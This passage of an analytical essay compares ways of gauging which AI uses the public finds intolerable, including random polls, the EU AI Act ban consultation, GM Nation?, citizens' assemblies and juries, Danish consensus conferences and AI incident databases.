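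A survey is the simplest way to ask the public. Researchers choose adults at random, each with the same chance of selection, and count every answer equally. A professor's answer has the same weight as a cleaner's, and companies have no say, even if they employ lobbyists. The sample can be small, even in a large country. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people give some answer, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an answer that 72% of 3,513 people give, that is 1.5 percentage points, whether the country has five million inhabitants or 70 million.

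But giving everyone equal weight can leave the decision to people who don't bear the risk. Suppose an AI system affects 1% of adults. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 of them, and the other 1,980 would decide whether the risk to those 20 was acceptable. Researchers can partly correct for this by recruiting extra people from the affected group and reporting their answers separately. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) focused particularly on people with low digital skills, people on low incomes, and Black and Asian people, because surveys usually include too few of them.

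The public doesn't seem to want to decide alone, either. Ipsos' *GM Food* asked 1,363 people in Britain in 2003 who should be involved in decisions about genetically modified (GM) food. Of these, 81% wanted the general public involved, 77% wanted university scientists, and 55% wanted even the biotechnology industry. DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, found in its 2025/26 survey of attitudes to science and technology that 73% of adults wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates.

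### What recent polls asked about AI

Few of the recent British polls asked people directly what AI should be forbidden to do. The closest is a 2025 Opinium poll for Nesta, a British innovation charity. As Horton (2025) reported in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, 41% of more than 2,000 adults said that AI is dangerous and should not be used in the public sector. Taken literally, that answer supports a ban far wider than anything in the European Union's AI Act, since it would cover even the software that sorts a council's emails.

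The largest of the British surveys asked about regulation instead. The research agency NatCen conducted it for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, it ran in November 2024 on a panel that the agency recruits by random selection. Many commercial polls instead use people who sign up to answer surveys, then adjust the results to match the population. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of 3,513 UK residents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. In later polling for the same institute, which TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find* describes, 89% supported an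 independent AI regulator with power to enforce rules.

These majorities are large, but they support regulation in general. A person who wants a regulator may want it to license emotion recognition at work, to ban the practice, or to leave it alone and focus on scams. Comfort is also a poor guide to what people find intolerable, because someone can be uncomfortable with driverless cars and still not want to stop others from using them.

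The same gap appears in a survey of people who avoid AI. Deltapoll questioned 2,055 UK adults in June 2026 for King's College London and Responsible AI UK, a research programme. RAi UK (2026) reports that people are becoming more cautious about AI and that some limit or reject its use, although they acknowledge potential benefits. But people can avoid AI themselves without wanting it banned.

One American poll did ask about stopping a technology. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a poll of 2,000 US adults alongside a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible. The 64% includes people who would accept superhuman AI under those conditions, so it overstates the share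 who consider it intolerable.

### Invented answers, closed lists and loaded wording

Pollsters have long known that people will answer questions about things they have never heard of. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how people perceive risks, argues in its post *Weekend update* that surveys on GM food have this problem and so don't measure a real opinion. Respondents do very badly on tests of what GM food is. They also say, incorrectly, that they carefully avoid eating it and that it is already heavily regulated and labelled.

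Public awareness of AI varies widely by use. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that 93% of people in the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey had heard of driverless cars and 90% of facial recognition in policing, but only 18% had heard of AI being used for welfare benefits. Most respondents therefore first heard of AI in welfare from the survey's own description of it.

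Defenders of surveys can reasonably reply that AI as a whole is no longer obscure. DSIT found that 97% of UK adults had at least heard of it and 56% had used the kind that produces human-like text or speech. People can also judge a use that the questionnaire explains to them, just as they can judge a proposed road without being engineers. And they don't always pretend to have a view. When Ipsos offered a middle option in its GM survey, 39% of respondents said they neither supported nor opposed GM food. The reply works better for chatbots and police cameras than for benefit screening, where few people know about the system and the harm falls on a minority.

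A closed list of questions creates a different problem, because people can react only to what the researchers thought of. The Ada Lovelace and Turing survey covered eight uses of AI, six of them repeated from the previous round. Repeating questions lets researchers track changes in opinion, but the survey may then have no question about a harm that emerged between rounds. The Delphi study's list of 24 risks had the same weakness.

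Researchers can let people answer in their own words instead. *Exploring public discourses about emerging technologies through statistical clustering* groups such answers statistically, so the categories come from the respondents. The method is good at showing what people bring up unprompted but less good at showing what they would forbid. Someone who writes about job losses without mentioning social scoring hasn't necessarily rejected a ban on it and may just not have thought of it.

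The choice of words also gives whoever pays for a poll some influence over the result. The same paper warns that vested interests can misrepresent the will of the people through opinion polls, deliberately or through poor technique. The Future of Life Institute wanted a prohibition when it published its poll, and the Ada Lovelace Institute argues that Britain is making AI law more slowly than the public expects. These positions don't make the figures wrong, but a question about AI that is "proven safe and controllable" mentions no downside of waiting, such as a delayed medicine, and a company could write an equally one-sided question about cures.

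Nesta's statement is awkward because it joins two claims, though it isn't biased towards any campaign. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but still wants hospitals to use it carefully can't answer accurately, nor can someone who thinks it is harmless but a waste of public money. Nobody can tell how many of the 41% would have agreed with the second half alone.

Pollsters can measure such problems by giving two versions of a question to randomly chosen halves of the sample. Because the split is random, a large difference between the halves' answers must come from the wording. Separating Nesta's two claims in this way would cost little and show whether four in ten British adults really want AI out of public services.

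### Who answered the European Commission

The European Commission held an open consultation about its AI bans in late 2024, well before its 2026 review of them. It asked for examples and difficult cases to help it write guidelines on interpreting the bans, not for views on whether to have them, because they were already law and would apply from 2 February 2025. The interpretation affects how much each ban prohibits. For example, a very narrow definition of "social scoring" would leave few practices covered by that ban.

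The Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, analysed the answers under a contract with the Commission. Its report, CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), gives these shares:

| Type of respondent | Share |
|---|---|
| Other industry organisations | 20.9% |
| Providers of AI systems | 15.1% |
| Civil society organisations | 14.1% |
| Others | 13.3% |
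| Deployers of AI systems | 11.2% |
| Academia | 10.7% |
| Public authorities | 8.1% |
| Citizens | 5.7% |

Industry organisations, providers (which develop AI systems) and deployers (which use them) made up 47.2% of the respondents. People who described themselves as citizens made up 5.74%, or about 22 out of 383, fewer than the 25 respondents from the United States. Belgium has less than 3% of the EU's population but supplied 15.1% of the respondents, presumably because many associations have offices in Brussels. Five member states had no respondents. CEPS concluded that the consultation may not fully represent the interests of the people AI affects most.

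The consultation's format made this result almost inevitable. The questionnaire had 88 questions, many about the meaning of single phrases in the law. The Commission published it only in English and left it open for four weeks, from 13 November to 11 December. A bank with a compliance department can justify the time, because the outcome may decide whether its software is legal. A claimant flagged for fraud by an algorithm would need to know that the consultation existed, read legal English and find the time to respond.

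Even so, the 5.74% figure understates how much respondents spoke for the public. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, counts as one respondent, just as a single citizen does. Digital rights groups such as Access Now also took part, and about 18% of respondents submitted a collective answer on behalf of several organisations. Counting submissions makes little sense when one may represent millions of people and another a single firm. The Commission could also reasonably say that it was looking for good examples rather than votes.

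The open consultation drew some examples that a random sample would probably have missed. Many respondents cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped flag claims as possible fraud and led to racial profiling. Others described a Danish system that looks for welfare fraud and flags people with "unusual" living arrangements. Only 18% of the British public had heard of AI in welfare. Respondents also named Clearview AI and PimEyes, two companies that search for faces in images from the internet, in connection with the ban on building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately. An open consultation can therefore be a good way to find harms, even when it is a poor measure of how many people consider them intolerable.

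### Asking for clarity in opposite directions

CEPS found strong demand for clearer guidelines. On social scoring, 168 respondents wanted the Commission to clarify what counts as evaluating people by their behaviour or characteristics, while 46 thought nothing in the ban needed clarification. On emotion recognition, 155 wanted to know what counts as identifying or inferring an emotion, and 45 wanted nothing clarified. Respondents disagreed, however, about what the clarification should say, which these totals don't show.

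Two submissions from the last day of the consultation show how much the respondents differed. One, *Multi-stakeholder consultation for Commission guidelines* (2024), came from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which defends civic freedoms. The other came from the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME, 2024), whose members are in the finance industry.

| Issue | ECNL | AFME |
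|---|---|---|
| What counts as AI | Presume that the law covers every algorithmic and predictive system until someone shows otherwise | Leave out simpler techniques, such as linear regression, logistic regression and decision trees |
| "Autonomy" in the definition | Don't define it further, because providers would use the definition to escape the law | Define it, and leave out models that rely entirely on human input for design and training and can't take decisions that directly affect the final user |
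| Lending and credit | Lists high-risk lending algorithms among systems that exploit vulnerable people | Leave out credit scoring, which existing financial rules already govern |
| "Significant harm" | Examine it thoroughly, or the ban could become "an empty shell" | State the threshold at which harm begins and at which it becomes significant |

Both organisations wanted more clarity about "significant harm", so a simple count of responses would put them on the same side. But ECNL feared that a strict reading would leave harmful manipulation legal, while AFME wanted its members to know exactly what the ban covered. AFME's proposal on regression would also have a large practical effect, because many credit scores rest on logistic regression, and a system that isn't legally AI can't break a ban on AI practices, however it treats the person it scores.

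Respondents also disagreed about the other bans. Many wanted the crime prediction ban to explicitly exempt software that detects fraud and money laundering. ECNL wanted it to cover any predictive policing system that plays a "determining role" in a decision, even if a human formally makes that decision. The Commission had proposed to exclude readily apparent expressions, such as smiles, from the emotion recognition ban. ECNL objected that smiles are open to interpretation, and asked the Commission to include labels such as "suspicious" and "untrustworthy". It also wanted the Commission to extend the ban to policing and migration, and to delete a reference to therapeutic uses because some companies might exploit it. Other respondents saw benefits in emotion recognition, such as supporting mental health.

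Respondents' interests explain much, but not all, of this pattern. AFME's members would save money if credit scoring fell outside the law. They are also right that several sets of rules already govern it, and the Commission used similar reasoning in 2026 when it declined to propose a ban on AI for malware. The consultation can't show how the answers would have changed if citizens had made up 47% of respondents and industry 6%. Finding that out would have required asking a random sample the same questions.

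### GM Nation?

British researchers did almost exactly that in 2003, after a national debate on whether farmers should be allowed to grow GM crops commercially. The government funded the debate, called GM Nation?, and ran it alongside scientific and economic reviews. *Science policy and society* (Gaskell, 2004) quotes the debate's official aim, which was to inform ministers about the "nature and spectrum" of public views, particularly at the grass roots. The debate was not intended as a referendum.

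The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* describes how it worked. Organisers first held workshops, mostly with people who weren't active on the issue, and used the results to frame the questions. This answers the complaint about closed lists well, because ordinary people helped decide what to ask. Six regional events followed, then hundreds of local meetings open to anyone. The journalist Michael McCarthy put the total at 675. Within about six weeks, 36,557 people filled in a feedback form on paper or online.

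GMWatch, a campaign site, preserves the official report's analysis of the forms in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003). Of the respondents, 54% said in their own words that they never wanted GM crops grown in the United Kingdom. Another 18% would accept them only without any risk of cross-contamination, 13% wanted more research before a decision, and 2% found them acceptable in any circumstances. Only 8% were happy to eat GM food, and 86% were not.

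Biotechnology companies called the results unreliable. CropGen, an industry-funded lobby group, said that meetings attracted at most about 1% of a town's population and that opponents of GM had organised and chaired many of them. The Soil Association, which represents organic farmers, had been invited to nearly 50 meetings and found that people were determined to be fair.

The organisers checked the responses for signs of distortion. In a random sample of 200 forms, three contained an identical list of questions, and the organisers found no other trace of a coordinated campaign. They also compared people who had attended GM meetings before the debate (28%) with those who had not (69%), and found no statistically significant difference in their answers. About 22% of the respondents took part in the debate only by filling in a form, and they held much the same views as everyone else.

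None of these checks could detect the main problem, that people who didn't care enough to return a form were missing, because they all compared respondents with other respondents. Matching respondents to the population by age and gender wouldn't have helped much either. Women, who were more hostile than men, made up 54% of respondents and 51% of the population, but correcting that imbalance would have moved the share who said "never", also 54%, by less than half a percentage point.

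### Ten recruited groups and a random sample

To find out whether a silent majority thought differently, the organisers recruited ten discussion groups and excluded anyone with much prior knowledge of GM or involvement in the controversy. Each group met twice, and its members looked into the subject during the two weeks between meetings. They shared many of the concerns on the forms, but they were less certain and more willing to see benefits, such as cheaper medicines. They wanted to delay the growing of GM crops rather than abandon the technology.

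Their attitudes also hardened over the two weeks. They became more convinced of the medical benefits, but much more worried about the risks and about long-term effects on health. Because the members stayed the same throughout, the change suggests that some of the hostility on the forms came from learning about GM, not just from the kind of person who fills in forms. But nearly three-quarters of those who returned forms said the debate hadn't changed their views, so most of them had evidently made up their minds beforehand.

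The organisers at first treated the groups as a control that confirmed the findings of the open debate, though ten small groups could not have measured national opinion. After Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend challenged the organisers' claim in a letter to *Nature*, the organisers played it down and said the groups were mainly useful for tracking how views developed.

Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) made a better comparison in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*. Shortly after the debate, they asked a representative sample of 1,363 people equivalent questions. They found that the open responses weren't fully representative and that British opinion was fragmented, with considerable ambivalence as well as outright opposition.

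| | Returned forms | Representative survey |
|---|---|---|
| People | 36,557 | 1,363 |
| Overall view | 54% never want GM crops grown in the UK | 36% oppose GM food, 13% support it, 39% neither |
| Confident in regulation | 7% | 19% |
| Not confident in regulation | 87% | 55% |

The people who filled in the forms weren't chosen at random, so the margin of error formula for random samples doesn't apply to the 86% who were unhappy about eating GM food. The formula would give that figure a margin of only 0.4 points, compared with 2.5 points for the 36% in the survey. Another 36,000 forms from the same sort of people would have narrowed the margin further without correcting the figure.

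The figures on regulation give a rough estimate of how strong the self-selection was. People without confidence in the regulators outnumbered those with it by about 12 to 1 on the forms and about 3 to 1 in the survey. If the questions had been identical, these ratios would mean that people who distrusted the regulators were about four times as likely to return a form as people who trusted them.

The questions were not quite identical. The forms asked about the development of GM crops, while the survey asked about GM food. The forms also had no neutral option apart from "don't know/unsure", so some people who would have chosen the middle option in the survey may have disagreed on the form. But this can't explain the whole difference. Even if everyone in the survey who chose the middle option or had no opinion had sided with the critics, 19% would still have been confident, compared with 7%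 on the forms. The comparison is good evidence of a composition effect, but it doesn't measure the effect's size precisely.

GM Nation? is also evidence that open consultations can correctly show which way public opinion leans. In the representative survey, opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one. The independent evaluators of GM Nation? concluded that outright opposition was probably lower than the forms suggested, but they did not conclude that the public favoured GM food. In *Conduct of the GM public debate*, a House of Commons committee called the debate innovative but found that it hadn't reached beyond a self-selecting group.

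Whether self-selection would have changed the decision on a ban depends on how the responses are aggregated. If a ban requires a majority, the forms would lead to one, since 54% answered "never", but the survey would not, since 36% were opposed. If opponents only need to outnumber supporters, both would lead to a ban.

*Experiences in Engaging the Public on Biotechnology Advances and Regulation* points out that nobody had defined in advance what effect the public's input would have, and some participants suspected that ministers had already decided. In March 2004 the government rejected a general ban and agreed, with conditions, to let farmers grow one type of GM maize. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew it the same month, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

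## The case for informed citizens: assemblies, juries and consensus conferences

The ten small groups in GM Nation? had two weeks to look into genetically modified crops before meeting again to discuss them. Citizens' assemblies go further, giving a few dozen members several days of briefings and discussion. A citizens' jury is usually smaller and answers a narrower question. In a consensus conference, a format Denmark made famous, a lay panel tries to agree on a joint text.

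Defenders say that these methods combine the fairness of a random sample with some of the knowledge of an expert panel. A poll can show what people think of AI in welfare when most of them have only just heard of it, while an assembly tries to estimate what they would think after studying it. According to Nenad Stojanović of the University of Geneva, quoted in the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, an assembly "transforms intuitive opinion into reflective judgment". It also reaches people whom open consultations miss. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, says consensus conferences let "the politically unorganized" develop an informed view. Organized groups, such as banking trade associations and digital rights groups, don't get seats but may appear as witnesses.

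The members become less typical of the public as they learn. Defenders accept this because they want to know what the public would conclude if everyone had the time to learn.

### From 7,000 letters to 40 seats

The EPFL AI Center, at the Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the assembly worked. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex, and the organisers sent a questionnaire about AI to all of them. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and able to give up four days.

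The organisers then drew 40 members by a weighted lottery. They set targets for age, sex, education and political position, and adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to meet them. Graduates made up 49.2% of the volunteers but 37.5% of the final group. About 17% of the graduates who volunteered were therefore selected, compared with 28% of the other volunteers.

During the first weekend, the members agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI, and questioned experts and two members of parliament. Small groups wrote down the issues that mattered to them, and the members voted to narrow these to eight clusters. During the second weekend, the assembly cut the eight to five, partly by merging some. Five groups each took one issue, set objectives and drafted proposals. The whole assembly then debated the drafts, settled disputes by vote and edited the final wording on a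 large screen.

### What 734 people feared and 40 proposed

The questionnaire asked all 734 respondents how much six possible harms worried them. The table shows their answers beside the assembly's closest proposals.

| Possible harm | Very or extremely concerned | What the assembly proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and other malicious use | 81% | A federal task force against cybercrime |
| Difficulty telling real content from fake | 77% | A label certifying that a human made something |
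| Loss of privacy | 65% | Legislation, an independent audit body and public courses on data protection |
| AI that is too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | Nothing specific |
| Job losses | 59% | Retraining, and a tax or levy on providers that cause lasting job losses |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | Only general calls for ethical rules and respect for human rights |

The assembly acted on the top three fears but didn't strictly follow the survey's order. When respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, 40% picked preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI and about 17% picked preventing unemployment and supporting workers. The assembly made work one of its five issues but didn't make uncontrolled AI a separate issue.

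It also discussed a harm that wasn't among the six. Members worried that people would become dependent on AI and lose touch with one another, and they proposed more public money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre. Citizens who set their own agenda can raise concerns that a closed questionnaire leaves out, but governments can't ban loneliness, so this concern led to a funding proposal instead of a ban.

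In the English translation, none of the proposals bans a use or capability of AI. The nearest thing to a red line is in the preamble, where members call for limits on AI's ability to make decisions autonomously. They also want everyone to be free to choose whether to use AI. Neither demand became a proposal that a legislator could adopt.

The organisers asked for issues, objectives and proposals, and never asked which uses of AI were intolerable, so the results don't show that informed citizens dislike bans. Another Swiss assembly, on health, voted on ten specific measures and adopted six. One of the six, according to the Centre for Democracy Studies Aarau's *Citizen assembly supports the introduction of a federal health law*, was to tighten bans on advertising nicotine and alcohol. Citizens may well vote for a ban when they are asked about a specific one.

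### Conditions in Ireland and Britain

In Ireland, a jury of 24 people considered AI in health care between September and December 2024. IPPOSI, a platform that brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry, organised it. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that the jury made 25 recommendations. The jury wanted a statutory regulator with powers to license AI and penalise breaches, a separate commissioner to handle complaints, and contingency plans for when systems fail.

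The jurors also declared that AI in health care "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them". Taken literally, that would prohibit any system that diagnoses patients without a clinician. But they supported the early use of high-quality, low-risk tools under human supervision, according to Medical Independent's *Regulation for AI in healthcare required sooner rather than later* (2025). They treated most medical AI as what Britain's Health and Safety Executive would call a tolerable risk.

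The Citizens' Biometrics Council came closer to asking for a ban. The Ada Lovelace Institute set it up in 2020 to consider facial recognition, voice recognition and similar technologies. According to *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021), 50 people from the Bristol and Manchester areas took part in 60 hours of workshops and then said what is or isn't OK. They recommended that the technologies "shouldn't be rolled out on a large scale" until laws are in place, and they rejected their use for "social control". Most of their other recommendations set conditions, such as consent, data security, and an independent body that could license some uses and refuse others.

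Small groups drafted these recommendations, and the full council didn't have to agree on them. Peppin presents them as a range of conclusions rather than a consensus, and some are incompatible. One would require 99% accuracy in police use and at least 95% elsewhere, while another would require 100%. The 99% figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that a system wrongly flags 1% of innocent people, which would be about 1,000 people in a crowd of 100,000. A legislator would need a specialist to turn the recommendation into a legal standard, and a rule for combining the groups' recommendations to decide which figure the council wanted.

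The council did influence the work of Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. In November 2022 the regulator went back to the council's members for their views on its planned approach to biometrics, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public*.

### Thirty-six jurors and an unexplained diagnosis

In February 2019, two British juries considered the more precise question of whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that makes them less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how 18 jurors in Manchester and 18 in Coventry answered after five days of evidence and discussion.

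The jurors compared three imaginary systems. System A gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. System B matched the expert and gave a partial explanation, showing which factors mattered but not how. System C beat the expert and explained nothing. The jurors voted on which system to use in four settings:

| Setting | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
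| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In health care, the jurors overwhelmingly preferred accuracy over explanation. On kidney transplants, one group wrote: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In recruitment, they thought an explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time, and they didn't believe there was always one best candidate. In criminal justice, some doubted AI could judge whether a person would reoffend.

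A law that required an explanation for every AI decision would forbid system C everywhere, including the stroke ward, where 31 of 36 jurors wanted it. Van der Veer and colleagues therefore recommend different rules for different fields. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute drew on the juries in their guidance on explaining AI decisions.

Physicians seemed to value explanations more than the jurors did. In an earlier survey of 170 physicians, 88% preferred AI that explains itself. But nobody had told them that explanations might reduce accuracy, which may account for some of the difference. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because the jurors also answered a question whose wording didn't mention accuracy, and only 10 of the 36 said it was very or fairly important for a person to receive an explanation for strokes. Doctors also have their own reasons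 to want explanations, because they have to answer for the decision.

The Irish jury's insistence on human supervision is in some tension with these results. A doctor who receives a machine's diagnosis without reasons has little to check it against, and one British juror predicted that doctors would sometimes follow such a machine when it was wrong.

### Denmark's lay panels and its parliament

Denmark has the longest record of lay panels on technology. Its parliament created the Danish Board of Technology in 1986, and the Board held more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia, an online collection of case studies. The first dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Usually, a panel of 12 to 16 people spent two weekends preparing and then questioned witnesses at a public conference, according to *The Danish Consensus Conference*. The panel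 had to reach consensus, a much stricter rule than the majority votes in Switzerland.

Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, trace the case for lay panels to the nineteenth-century Danish thinker N.F.S. Grundtvig, who held that ordinary people understood the practical life of a community better than the learned did. In the 1970s and 1980s, Danish critics of science argued that each expert was tied to a field and its interests, so only lay people could judge a technology on behalf of society as a whole. On this view, 14 citizens are worth hearing because they have no speciality to protect, even if they aren't statistically representative of the population.

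At least one conference helped to produce a ban. A lay panel concluded that employers should never require blood tests from job applicants. Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology* reports that Parliament debated the matter and banned the requirement in 1992, partly because of the conference. The subject suited a lay panel because, although members needed to learn what a blood test could reveal, whether an employer should be allowed to know it was a question of values. The account relies partly on an interview with a project manager at the Board, who may have favored its successes.

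Such cases were rare. Horst and Irwin found it very hard to identify recommendations that had gone directly into policy, although foreign admirers claimed that the Danish parliament routinely used the panels' findings. Heierbacher cites a survey in which 75% of Danish members of parliament knew of the conferences, but only 13% of those, or about one member in ten overall, thought the conferences sometimes led to debates, laws or other initiatives. Reports often arrived years before parliament took up a subject, or a few months after it had decided.

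The Board was also politically vulnerable. In 2002 a new prime minister attacked the "tyranny of experts", and his government put the Board on a list of bodies to close, even though its best-known method gave ordinary people the final word. It survived with less money until 2011, when the government dissolved it and a private foundation took over its work. A legal guarantee may not help much either. In Belgium, deliberative committees have a legal basis in Brussels and Wallonia, but Swissinfo reports that neither region has launched new proceedings since 2024.

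### Who accepts the invitation

The Swiss lottery started with 7,000 random addresses, but only 2.5% of the people who received a letter were available for all four days. The 177 volunteers were more educated than the 734 survey respondents and less often on the political right. Among the respondents, 11.2% placed themselves between 8 and 10 on a left-right scale from 0 to 10, compared with 6.8% of the volunteers. The weighted draw raised the share to 8.1%.

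Weighting can correct only for traits that the organisers include. The Swiss targets left out people's attitudes to AI, though the questionnaire had asked about them. If people who find AI alarming are more willing to spend two weekends on it, a panel that matches the public in age and education will still be more alarmed than the public. The Irish jury had a similar problem at the application stage because, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, any adult living in Ireland could apply.

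The British organisers dealt with this better. For the explanation juries, they tried to match jurors' prior views on fully automated decisions to those in a national survey of 2,074 adults. Among the jurors, 22% were not at all comfortable with such decisions, compared with 26% of survey respondents. The Biometrics Council recruited through a market research agency rather than by lottery, but its selection criteria included attitudes to the use of data.

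Payment also helps to recruit people with no particular interest in AI, whom volunteering usually leaves out. The explanation juries advertised mainly on a job website and paid £500 for the week, so they probably attracted people who were more interested in the money than the subject.

### Who chooses the question and the witnesses

Members of an assembly learn most of what they know about the topic from people the organisers invite. In Switzerland, the main lecturer was Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL centre that organised and helped to fund the event. The assembly later proposed lasting public funding for AI research, and gave as examples EPFL and Apertus, a language model that EPFL researchers helped to build. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. This suggests that the staff behaved fairly, but members can't easily judge whether a witness they never heard would have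 changed their minds. The lectures may not have influenced the proposal, since 57% of the survey respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, far more than trusted technology companies.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which had called for a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019, chose the materials and speakers for the Biometrics Council with advice from an oversight group. The speakers included police strategists and technology developers as well as campaigners. The members mostly recommended conditions and did not fully endorse the institute's moratorium.

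According to the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed citizens' juries in the 1970s, three independent overseers checked the explanation juries' materials for bias, and two experts presented opposing arguments. The witnesses still differed between settings. For health care, the jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the other two settings, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the votes. A patient on a waiting list makes a vivid case for accuracy, so the choice of witnesses may explain some of the contrast between health care and the other settings.

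Even when the witnesses are balanced, a narrow question limits what citizens can say. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares two conferences held in 1998, a Swiss one on electricity and society and a French one on genetic modification in farming and food. It concludes that how democratic such a conference is depends heavily on how the organisers first frame the issue. The explanation juries, for instance, chose among three automated systems, so we can't tell from their votes how many jurors would have preferred to keep AI out of criminal justice altogether.

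### Manchester and Coventry

Small panels can also reach different verdicts by chance. Suppose 55% of a population would support a ban after hearing all the evidence. If organisers drew 40 people at random and each voted independently, the ban would fail to win a majority about 32% of the time. With 18 people, it would fail about 42% of the time. Quotas for traits such as age and education reduce this variation only to the extent that those traits predict people's views. Chance matters much less when opinion is lopsided. If 70% of the population supported the ban, a panel of 40 would fail to back it less than 1% of the time.

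Peppin replies that such panels can never be statistically representative and shouldn't try to be, because their purpose is to reflect the diversity of views in a population. That is a fair defence of a panel that collects arguments and concerns, but not of one whose majority vote is supposed to decide whether to ban something.

The two explanation juries had the same programme, witnesses and facilitators, which allows a rare test of whether separate juries reach the same result. Their votes were similar in three of the four settings. In recruitment, however, Manchester split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose system B. If all the jurors had come from the same pool and voted independently, a gap that wide in support for system B would occur less than 2% of the time in any one setting, and about 7% of the time in at least one of four. But the jurors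 had talked to one another before voting, and one persuasive speaker can sway a whole jury. The difference could therefore come from who sat on each jury or from how the discussion happened to go, and organisers who hold a single jury could not detect it.

### Which way opinions move

Few studies directly measure how members change their minds. In the Swiss assembly's exit survey, which 39 of the 40 members completed, members reported on average a more favourable view of AI than before, a statistically significant shift. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of the lectures, the discussions and an enjoyable four-day stay at a technology institute.

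The explanation juries offer indirect evidence. Beforehand, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improve. By the fourth day, 33 had chosen the unexplained system for matching kidneys, including at least 20 of the 23 sceptics. Some sceptics may have changed their minds, while others may always have been willing to make an exception for medicine.

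Opinions can also move the other way. The GM Nation? groups grew more worried about the risks, possibly because they researched the subject themselves, whereas the Swiss members learned about AI largely from people who work on it or regulate it.

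## The case for counting harms that have happened: incident databases

Some people would rather start from harms that have happened than from opinions, even informed ones. A company can tell a panel that its system is unlikely to hurt anybody, but lobbying can't change the fact that someone was wrongfully arrested or defrauded. On this view, a record of real harm needs no panel because nobody has to guess how likely the harm is.

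Aviation is the usual model for incident databases. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry keeps examining its own failures.

A record of events can also reveal what people overlook when they draw up a list of harms. Rao and colleagues, for example, found that developers and researchers had underrepresented malicious use and misinformation. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) tests an expert ranking against such a record. OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a top ten of security risks in software built on language models, and about 29 practitioners scored the candidates for the 2026 edition. Lambros and Wilson, who help lead the project, compared those scores with a ranking they derived from 6,639 recorded incidents.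 Agreement between the two rankings was about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, and the margin of error included zero.

The published list still gave the experts' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. That caution was reasonable, because about 95% of the incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities, and language models had sorted them into categories with mixed success. In the worst category, only 13% of the incidents belonged. The weak agreement may therefore reflect errors in the record as much as errors by the experts.

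### What the main collections count

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new event. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If so, the event isn't an AI incident. Near harm counts too, but only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, while one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't.

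The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also accepts reports from the public. It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). The repository also lists broader "issues". According to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), AIAAIC emphasises effects such as job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing.

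The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor that is almost entirely automated. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models pick out "incidents", in which AI led to harm, and "hazards", in which it plausibly could. Another model uses three articles from leading outlets to summarise each event and classify it by country, industry and type of harm.

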